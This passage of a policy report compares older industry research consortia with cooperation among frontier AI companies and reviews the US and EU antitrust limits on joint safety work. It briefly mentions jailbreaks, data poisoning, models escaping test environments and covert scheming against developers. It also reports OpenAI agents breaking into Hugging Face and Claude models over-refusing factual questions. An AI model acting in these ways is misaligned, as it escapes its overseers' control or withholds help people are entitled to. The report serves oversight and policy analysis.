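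The minutes suggest that the companies could keep a subject off the agenda even when the Commission wanted it there. They don't show that companies refused to develop a coronavirus vaccine, since the proposal was about regulation, nobody knew which disease would come next, and the Initiative already had a project on infections that spread from animals to people. The matching rule gave companies this power over the agenda, because a typical project had no budget until they had committed staff to it. Companies that contribute their scientists' time will choose work that is useful to them. A public partner that wants something else has to pay for it separately or find other contributors.

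Campaigners also objected that the EU set no price conditions on medicines developed with its money. Laverty and Meulien called this a legitimate question but said the Initiative was not designed to address it.

### The Innovative Health Initiative

The Innovative Health Initiative replaced the programme in November 2021 and will run until 2027. The main change was to make other industries full partners. The trade associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology now sit on the board beside EFPIA. Their members include many small firms, which made up 22% of participants in the first 16 projects.

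It also changed how topics are chosen. Anyone can now suggest one through a website, and a larger advisory panel includes health workers, patients and regulators. More calls have broader topics and let companies and public partners apply together from the start. But industry and other contributors must still cover at least 45% of a project's cost, so applicants need to find partners willing to commit that much, and they have only about three months to do it.

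The industries' veto remains as well. The Commission and the industry associations each have half of the board's votes, and a decision needs 75%.

The new rules partly address the complaint about access. If a project's clinical study leads to a product, the partners must do their best to make it widely available on fair and reasonable terms, during the project and for four years afterwards. This duty is weaker than a price cap, and four years may be too short for a medicine still in trials when the project ends.

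By October 2024 the first 16 projects had started, but too recently for the Commission to judge their results. One of them continues eTOX's work and aims to greatly reduce the number of animals used in standard safety studies by replacing new comparison groups with companies' records of untreated animals from past studies.

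## What frontier AI companies have pooled, 2023–2026

Frontier AI companies have cooperated mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, and more recently by letting outsiders test their models. They have never built a joint laboratory like SEMATECH's. The table sorts their cooperation into research, data, standards and inspection.

| Activity | What it shares | Who takes part | State in early December 2026 |
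|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Research | The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors | Two rounds of grants |
| Information-sharing agreement | Data | The Forum's members | In use since 2025 |
| Briefs and a rating framework | Standards | The Forum's members | Framework open for comment |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards, perhaps inspection | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned |
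| Mutual testing | Outside inspection | Anthropic and OpenAI | Carried out in 2025 |
| Embedded assessors | Outside inspection | OpenAI and four research organisations | Just starting |

Only the AI Safety Fund is a joint fund for research, and it is small.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed three main jobs for it, which were identifying good safety practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies and governments share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside it in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That count excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which are not members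 either.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require a company to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, to publish guidelines for assessing their risks, and to have a safety review that can delay or stop a release. These conditions give the Forum some credibility, but they also exclude careless companies, whose accidents could do the most harm to everyone else.

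Members must help fund the Forum for at least three years, but the membership criteria don't set an amount. SEMATECH's members committed to four years and owed a fixed share of their sales.

The Forum's own budget is small. Siviq, a website that publishes data from American non-profits' tax filings, lists the Forum's 2024 revenue as about $2.0 million and its expenses as about $1.0 million. If the six members had provided all the revenue in equal shares, each would have paid about $330,000. A budget of this size can cover a small staff, meetings and reports, but not a research programme.

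### Research: a fund of just over $10 million

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. It pays independent researchers to study how to make frontier models safer and how outsiders can test them in a standard way. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes it as a "$10 million+ initiative". Some of that money came from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn, so the companies gave less than the total.

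The Fund has made two rounds of grants. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money itself since then, so the companies' own industry body now oversees grants for research on models like theirs.

Companies joined SEMATECH and the Structural Genomics Consortium to get research they needed themselves. The AI Safety Fund instead gives grants to outsiders, as a charity would. This makes the research more independent but also makes free-riding easy. The Forum says it will spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects on urgent problems, which suggests the fund is running down rather than becoming a permanent programme.

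The founders had also planned a public library of tests for frontier models, which they said in 2023 would be a strong early focus of the Forum. It could have saved a lot of duplicated work, as SEMATECH's common methods for testing machines did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update by the end of July 2026. Many discuss how to test models, but the list contains no library of tests.

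The Forum has developed some test data for members under its information-sharing agreement instead of publishing it. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and developers may accidentally train a model on questions published online.

### Data: warnings about threats

The members signed that agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three kinds of information:

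- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its developer has tried to block, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind them and how they operate.
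- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Jailbreaks are natural for rivals to share. A technique that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so an early warning can help the second company block it. The warning also reveals little about how the first company built its model. For much the same reason, SEMATECH's members could share machines more easily than process recipes.

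In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum said the exchanges had supported members' efforts to make their models safer.

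But it did not say how many warnings members had exchanged, which companies had sent them, or whether any warning had led a company to fix a problem. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much members use the exchange. The airlines' data pool, ASIAS, also keeps its records secret, but it has published the number of operators taking part and the results of some studies, and government auditors have examined it.

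Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But members could publish the yearly number of warnings and the average time they took to act on them without helping attackers.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, so a member can collect other companies' warnings and send few of its own. The agreement's three categories also don't clearly cover a company's own accidents and near-misses. If a model breaks out of a test environment, the company might report the ability as a capability of concern without admitting that its controls failed. Companies would be most reluctant to reveal such failures, even though other companies most need to know about them. In its February update, the Forum described incident reporting as a separate channel that should eventually fit together with the Forum's own channel.

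The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This would help with the problem of shared harm, because an attacker who can't get past a member's safeguards can try another company's model.

### Standards: rating jailbreaks

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's publications are guidance. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists work on biology, on cyber risks and security, and on companies' safety frameworks, which are their rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. One of the Forum's 2026 briefs concerns adversarial distillation, in which someone uses a company's model without permission to train another one. Members have both a commercial and a safety interest in preventing this.

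In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft framework for comparing jailbreaks that get past a model's cyber safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the framework is needed because two organisations may judge the same jailbreak differently and fix minor ones before dangerous ones. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for flaws in ordinary software.

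The framework combines scores in four categories:

- capability gain, or how much dangerous ability the jailbreak unlocks
- capability scope, or how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- ease of deployment, or how readily an attacker can use it
- ease of discovery, or how readily an attacker can find it

Ranking two jailbreaks is fairly easy if one is worse in every category. It is harder if one lets an expert plan a serious attack after a week of preparation, while the other gives minor help to anyone who pastes in a paragraph of text. Their order then depends on how much weight the framework gives to severity and ease of use. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could base its weights on decades of accident records. AI companies have no comparable record of the damage from jailbreaks, so their weights depend more on judgement.

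The Forum calls the framework preliminary and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. It still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and whether higher ratings mean more risk. Five of its six members, all but Meta, provided statements of support for the announcement. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, which it was developing with partner companies.

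If the ratings prove reliable, they could also make the information-sharing agreement more useful. The drug companies in eTOX had to agree on common terms before they could combine their animal studies. AI companies likewise need a shared scale before anyone can say whether serious jailbreaks are becoming more frequent.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that would set standards for the whole industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026. The body would test the most powerful models before release. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days in advance. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a legal condition for selling a model in the United States. Technical experts independent of the industry would hold most of the board seats.

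OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, the government oversees it, and the law requires most brokers to join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies also wanted federal oversight at first. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without the government, the new body would lack the kind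 of power FINRA has over brokers, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its rules.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the original American report, gives the most detailed account of what the Authority would do. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that the centre had enough resources.

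Membership is also unclear. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Their absence would leave a large gap at the start, because a developer can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

Companies outside the group worry instead that the largest developers will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he did not object to guardrails, only to who would write them. His complaint resembles T.J. Rodgers's description of SEMATECH as a country club. SEMATECH could not stop Cypress from selling chips, but a standards body could make it harder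 for a small developer to sell its models if customers or governments began to demand the body's approval.

The Authority was probably still a plan on 4 December 2026, as no reliable news report had announced a launch by then. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter who hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group was still considering leadership candidates and had not yet approached some of them. Some news aggregators describe the Authority as already launched, but the original reporting does not support this.

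### Inspection by a rival

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each published its results that August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the programming interfaces that customers use, but each relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

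Neither company's models were clearly better overall. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with those instructions, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks. The Claude models also refused to answer many factual questions, which kept them from making things up but made them less useful.

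A rival is a useful tester because it has different tests and no reason to overlook problems. It may be tempted to exaggerate what it finds, but both companies published their results, so each could dispute the other's.

The exercise was fairly easy to arrange because most of the access it required was available to any paying customer. Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models or let its rival examine an unreleased one. The results quickly went out of date because OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month the companies published them. To catch a problem before release, testers need access to the unreleased model, which a company is unlikely to give a direct competitor.

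### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that would examine models and safeguards inside the company. It was under pressure to do so because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the assessments would help it meet its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement that the leading American AI companies signed in September.

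The four have different jobs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training |
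| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find and fix faults |

(Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

Apollo will see some unreleased models, along with training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged. This is much deeper access than Anthropic had in 2025. Goodfire will act more as a consultant than an inspector, working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

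Critics compared these arrangements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

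That restriction matters because employees may know about problems that nobody has written down. At Reagan National Airport, for example, a group of controllers recognised the danger of the helicopter route years before the collision. An employee might not warn an assessor about a manager's decision if the company has to be told first.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. They can publish their findings, but only after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

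Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, and he later said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He may have reason to be bitter, but the restrictions he criticises are consistent with Apollo's description of its access.

The larger problem is that OpenAI chooses its own assessors and decides what they may see, whereas an airline doesn't choose its FAA inspector. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, similarly said that the White House accord gave the companies a lot of freedom and was "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

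The programme also isn't really pooling yet, because it involves only one AI company. If several companies gave the same assessors similar access, the assessors could compare the companies, which would make the programme more like a joint safety scheme. The planned Authority's certification of auditors might help.

### What SEMATECH's dues would raise

By a rough comparison, the AI Safety Fund is small next to what the two largest independent AI developers would owe each year under SEMATECH's dues, which were 1% of sales up to $15 million.

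The revenue figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. OpenAI's is from *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026), and Anthropic's, as of the end of July, is from *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). Both are annual rates based on recent business, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in a year.

| | Reported annual rate | Dues at 1%, no cap | Dues with the $15 million cap |
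|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $70 billion | $700 million | $15 million |
| Anthropic | More than $65 billion | $650 million | $15 million |
| Together | About $135 billion | $1.35 billion | $30 million |

Without the cap, the two companies would pay as much in three days as the AI Safety Fund has announced since 2023; with the cap, it would take them four months. The Fund's money also came from two other large companies and several philanthropists, so its total overstates what these two companies contributed.

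The result does not depend on OpenAI's exact revenue. In August, The Business Times put the company's annualized revenue at a little over $40 billion. At that level, its dues would be about $400 million without the cap and still $15 million with it.

The cap would greatly reduce dues because these companies are much larger than SEMATECH's members were. It applied to chip sales above $1.5 billion, and OpenAI's reported revenue is more than 45 times that. The cap would lower OpenAI's dues from 1% of its revenue to about 0.02%. Prices have nearly tripled since 1987, so if the cap were adjusted for inflation, the two companies would together pay somewhat over $80 million a year.

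The older consortia also spent far more in total. SEMATECH's members together paid about $100 million a year, roughly ten times what the AI Safety Fund has announced over its whole life. The Structural Genomics Consortium, which is much smaller than SEMATECH, asks each member for €5 million over five years, so two or three members together pay about as much as all contributors have given to the Fund.

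AI companies also do a lot of safety research themselves and publish some of it, which their competitors can use for free. Their staff also donate time to the Forum's work, and donated time doesn't count as revenue in an American non-profit's tax filing. Sarah Heck of Anthropic, for example, thanked security experts from the member companies for putting together the jailbreak framework. Some safety research needs little more than a few people and access to a model, whereas SEMATECH needed a chip plant and expensive machines.

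But each company still decides alone what to study and what to publish, and it can stop at any time. Publishing research doesn't commit a company to funding it jointly with others.

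## Antitrust law and joint safety work by AI companies

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. The law is fairly lenient toward joint research by rivals but much stricter about agreements between them to slow down.

### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

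Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They identify these in two main ways.

If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit output, a court normally presumes that the agreement is harmful and won't consider their reasons. Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakers who agree to charge $5 a loaf are breaking the law, but if they agreed to share the cost of testing a new oven, a court would ask whether their customers end up worse off.

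The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, and state attorneys general can sue too. But a company can't rely on officials' approval alone, because businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases and can normally recover three times their losses if they win.

### What the 1984 Act gives a joint venture

Supporters of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 argued that the threat of such lawsuits was holding back American technology. The Act gives companies that do research together two main protections:

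- **Judgment by effects.** A court can't treat a contract for joint research as illegal in itself. It has to apply the rule of reason.
- **Actual damages.** If the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. On a loss of $100 million, that saves the companies $200 million before interest and costs.

The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that the first protection is automatic. To get the second, the limit on damages, the companies must notify the department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, giving their names and the venture's aims. The department then publishes a short notice and keeps the rest confidential. The companies must also report any change of members within 90 days. The limit on damages doesn't apply to lawsuits that began before the notification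 took effect.

AI organisations already use this procedure. In December 2024, MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, notified the Department of Justice of changes in its membership.

The current version of the law, the U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, defines a joint venture broadly, including experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Congress added joint production with the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, too late for U.S. Memories, a joint chip-making venture that collapsed in 1990. In 2004 Congress extended the law to organisations that develop technical standards.

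The Act leaves out eight kinds of conduct. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| What the Act does not protect | Example |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need | Telling a rival next year's prices |
| Restricting or requiring what members sell or distribute, apart from the venture's own results | Agreeing to hold back a finished model |
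| Restricting or requiring members' other research, or the sharing of inventions made outside the venture, except to protect secrets | Agreeing not to train a larger model |
| Dividing up a market | One company takes business customers and another takes consumers |
| Exchanging information on production outside the venture that it doesn't reasonably need | Revealing how much computing capacity each company will have next year |
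| Restricting or requiring production outside the venture | Limiting the computing power each company uses to serve customers |
| Using existing facilities for joint production, unless the product or technology is new | Running an old model together in an existing data centre |
| Restricting or requiring other activities when the venture doesn't need it | Agreeing not to hire each other's engineers |

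Conduct on this list loses the Act's protection but isn't automatically illegal. Ordinary antitrust law applies, and a court may still use the rule of reason.

SEMATECH began three years after Congress passed the Act, and its design fitted the Act well. The Act did not yet cover joint production, and SEMATECH could not sell chips. Its members also remained free to do their own research.

Some of SEMATECH's work was closer to the limits of what the Act protects. Members compared costs such as electricity, and the Act protects such comparisons only if the venture reasonably needs the information. SEMATECH had a good argument that it needed the information, since its job was to improve manufacturing and the comparison was anonymous. Its one-year ban on selling jointly developed machines to non-members was harder to distinguish from a restriction on sales.

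### A fund, an exchange of findings and a common test

A common research fund carries little legal risk. Even if AI companies went far beyond their present AI Safety Fund and built a joint laboratory, a court would have to judge it by its effects. The court could rule against them if the laboratory became a way for them to compete less, as in the two-firm model when spillovers are small. But rivals are unlikely to harm their customers by sharing the cost of learning how to prevent a dangerous failure.

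The Act limits how a consortium can prevent free-riding. If the members agreed that each would spend a tenth of its own computing power on safety research, the Act would not protect the agreement, because the agreement would require research outside the venture. The members would take less legal risk by paying an equivalent amount into the common fund.

The Act also covers exchanges of safety findings. A rival learns very little about prices or strategy from a warning about a jailbreak. A warning about an unreleased model is more sensitive because it may reveal what the model can do and when its developer plans to release it. Felstead points out that companies that know each other's release dates and pricing plans could compete less hard even without a formal agreement. A neutral operator could remove such details before passing on the warning, much as MITRE removes airlines' identities.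 Companies should also put the arrangement in writing, because the Act's rule on judging research by its effects applies only to people making or carrying out a contract.

Information about cyberattacks has additional protection. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. The exemption could well cover a jailbreak that helps someone break into computers, but it might not cover a finding that a model deceives its testers. If it doesn't, companies sharing that finding would have to rely on the 1984 Act.

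In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor that his staff discussed information-sharing in AI "every single day" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Bloomberg had recently reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Assefi would not comment on that case.

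If AI companies agree to use a common safety test before releasing models, the antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do with the results. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work to design and try out safety tests. The agreement is still about research if each company then decides for itself whether to release its model, but a promise not to release any model that fails would restrict what the companies sell.

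Such a test can also keep out competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. Even a sensible threshold could keep out rivals, because a large developer might already have the staff and equipment to meet it.

The companies could leave the test to a standards organisation, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. To qualify for protection under the Act, the organisation would have to be open, balance different interests, make decisions by consensus, and provide due process and a way to appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part, so even if the Authority qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for agreements they made through it.

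### Why slowing down together is different

If four companies that would each have released a better model in March agree to wait until September, their customers go without all four improvements for six months. The companies may use the time for safety research, but the agreement itself only limits what they offer. Customers in the two-firm model also got less once the companies set output together as well, even though research increased.

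An AI company can slow down on its own, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down together assures it that they won't take its customers in the meantime. Members of an ordinary cartel want the same assurance when they agree to cut production. This similarity is the main legal difficulty with a joint slowdown, and it remains even if every company believes that its models are dangerous.

Notifying the government wouldn't solve the problem, because the Act doesn't protect agreements to delay releases, pause training or limit computing power. Delaying releases restricts sales, pausing training restricts members' own research, and limiting computing power can restrict production. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, similarly warns that a plaintiff could describe a joint slowdown as a restriction on output and that the Act gives only partial protection.

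The details of a pause matter a great deal. Felstead examines four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers may stop work on similar models.

| Version | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, without any agreement | Low, because Section 1 applies only to agreements |
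| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court may treat it as illegal in itself |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Still a risk, though objective tests and an independent auditor could support an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None under antitrust law |

The third version uses separate contracts, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so the central problem remains. OpenAI's decision to pause some training after the Hugging Face attack is much easier to defend, because a company can slow its own work without asking its rivals to do the same.

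Companies that agreed to a joint pause would presumably argue that it made the public safer. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. One expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, a joint pause could be illegal even under the rule of reason.

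The companies would have a better chance of persuading a court to consider the pause's effects before condemning it. Courts sometimes do this when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when rivals must agree on some things for their product to exist, as sports teams must agree on rules before they can play each other. AI companies can sell models without agreeing to pause, so the comparison with sport is weak. Their stronger argument is that the arrangement is unfamiliar, since courts have little experience with pauses of this kind.

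### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on how they would judge cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

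Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped the leading AI companies much. The limits suited small groups, but a safety body works better when more of the industry joins. If every leading developer joined, few rival research efforts might remain, and the companies would have trouble qualifying for the research safety zone.

The FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaborations between competitors in December 2024 and did not replace them. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies said that the guidelines did not reflect newer court decisions and used outdated methods of analysis. They also said that the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance to the public", as Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations* reports. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and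 now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

On 23 February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. They invited comments until 24 April on which topics and technologies it should cover, including the sharing of information and data. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had apparently not issued a replacement by early December.

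The withdrawal did not change the Sherman Act or the 1984 Act, so it did not make a joint research fund illegal. Companies lost an official explanation of how the agencies would assess their plans, but they can still describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it may respond.

### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

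Under the statute, whether AI companies need antitrust protection depends on what they want to discuss. They can already set up joint research on how to detect deception in a model. If they want to agree on how long to wait before training their next model, they have good reason to ask for protection. An informal waiver would not be enough, because a promise from the agencies not to sue wouldn't stop a private plaintiff.

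Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said he did not expect the company to need a waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He pointed to the airlines, which share sensitive safety information under existing law (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

The airline example supports sharing safety findings and agreeing on precautions, although the FAA made some of the most important precautions compulsory. Lehane is therefore probably right about most technical conversations. The example doesn't support an agreement to slow AI development, because the Commercial Aviation Safety Team didn't ask airlines to fly less or delay new routes.

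Almost immediately, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the conduct.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence that the companies went ahead without one. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

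A company can publicly support a rival's idea without agreeing to carry it out. The plaintiffs will probably need to show that the companies committed to slowing down together, rather than each deciding on its own after the same alarming events. Still, the case shows the danger of publicly asking competitors to slow down. If the companies did agree to slow down together, notifying the government now wouldn't reduce the damages in this lawsuit.

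Ferguson, the FTC chairman, objected to the companies' wider political programme. He said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that large companies could use new rules to keep out challengers while the exemption let them cooperate. This was his personal opinion, not an FTC decision.

His suspicion is reasonable when a few companies want to set conditions that every developer must meet. It is a weaker objection to a research fund under the 1984 Act, because the Act gives no exemption from antitrust law and does not protect agreements that divide a market or restrict sales.

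The Act's conditions for standards organisations require openness and a balance of interests, which partly addresses the complaint from Aidan Gomez of Cohere about who would write the rules. But an organisation can follow a fair procedure and still choose a standard that mainly large companies can afford to meet.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has been more welcoming. In mid-September he offered to meet any frontier AI company with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to address AI. An update could help companies exchange warnings, but the existing guidance covers technical threats, not the timing of releases.

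The companies may also want more than Amodei's phrase suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts itself, so the survey may not represent antitrust lawyers as a whole.

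### Felstead's proposals

Felstead suggests changing the 1984 Act to cover pauses that respond to specific safety risks. Companies would have to agree on a pause through a transparent process, limit its length and allow others to review it. He returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

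This change would prevent a court from ruling the pause illegal in itself. But it might not make the pause legal, because the Act requires courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and a lower risk of catastrophe isn't obviously such a factor. Congress would probably have to direct courts to consider safety as well. It would also have to change several exclusions, since a pause can restrict research, production and sales at once.

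His second proposal is an exemption, based on the 2015 cybersecurity law, for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version that would also protect companies helping each other to prevent or investigate these risks. The draft would remove antitrust liability for the exchanges it covers, though the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. This would give companies more certainty than the 1984 Act, under which they must still defend their cooperation in court. It isn't clear that the draft would protect a joint pause.

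In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with antitrust exceptions for safety coordination. Congress may take a long time to pass any such law, so Felstead also recommends new agency guidelines and greater use of business review letters. The agencies could issue these sooner, but the guidelines and letters would not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw them.

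### Joint research in the European Union

European competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they meet certain conditions, such as producing benefits that consumers share. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. According to the regulation, joint research can bring consumers better products, quicker launches and lower prices, especially if the partners contribute different skills.

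Europe's automatic exemption covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they make the agreement. The American Act has no such limit. AI companies above the limit could still cooperate in Europe, but they would have to assess the agreement themselves and be ready to defend it. An agreement to limit output or sales generally loses the exemption whatever the companies' market share, so a joint slowdown would face much the same difficulty in Europe as in the United States.

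## Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

Several people want AI companies to copy one of the older consortia, but they have different consortia in mind and want the companies to share quite different things.

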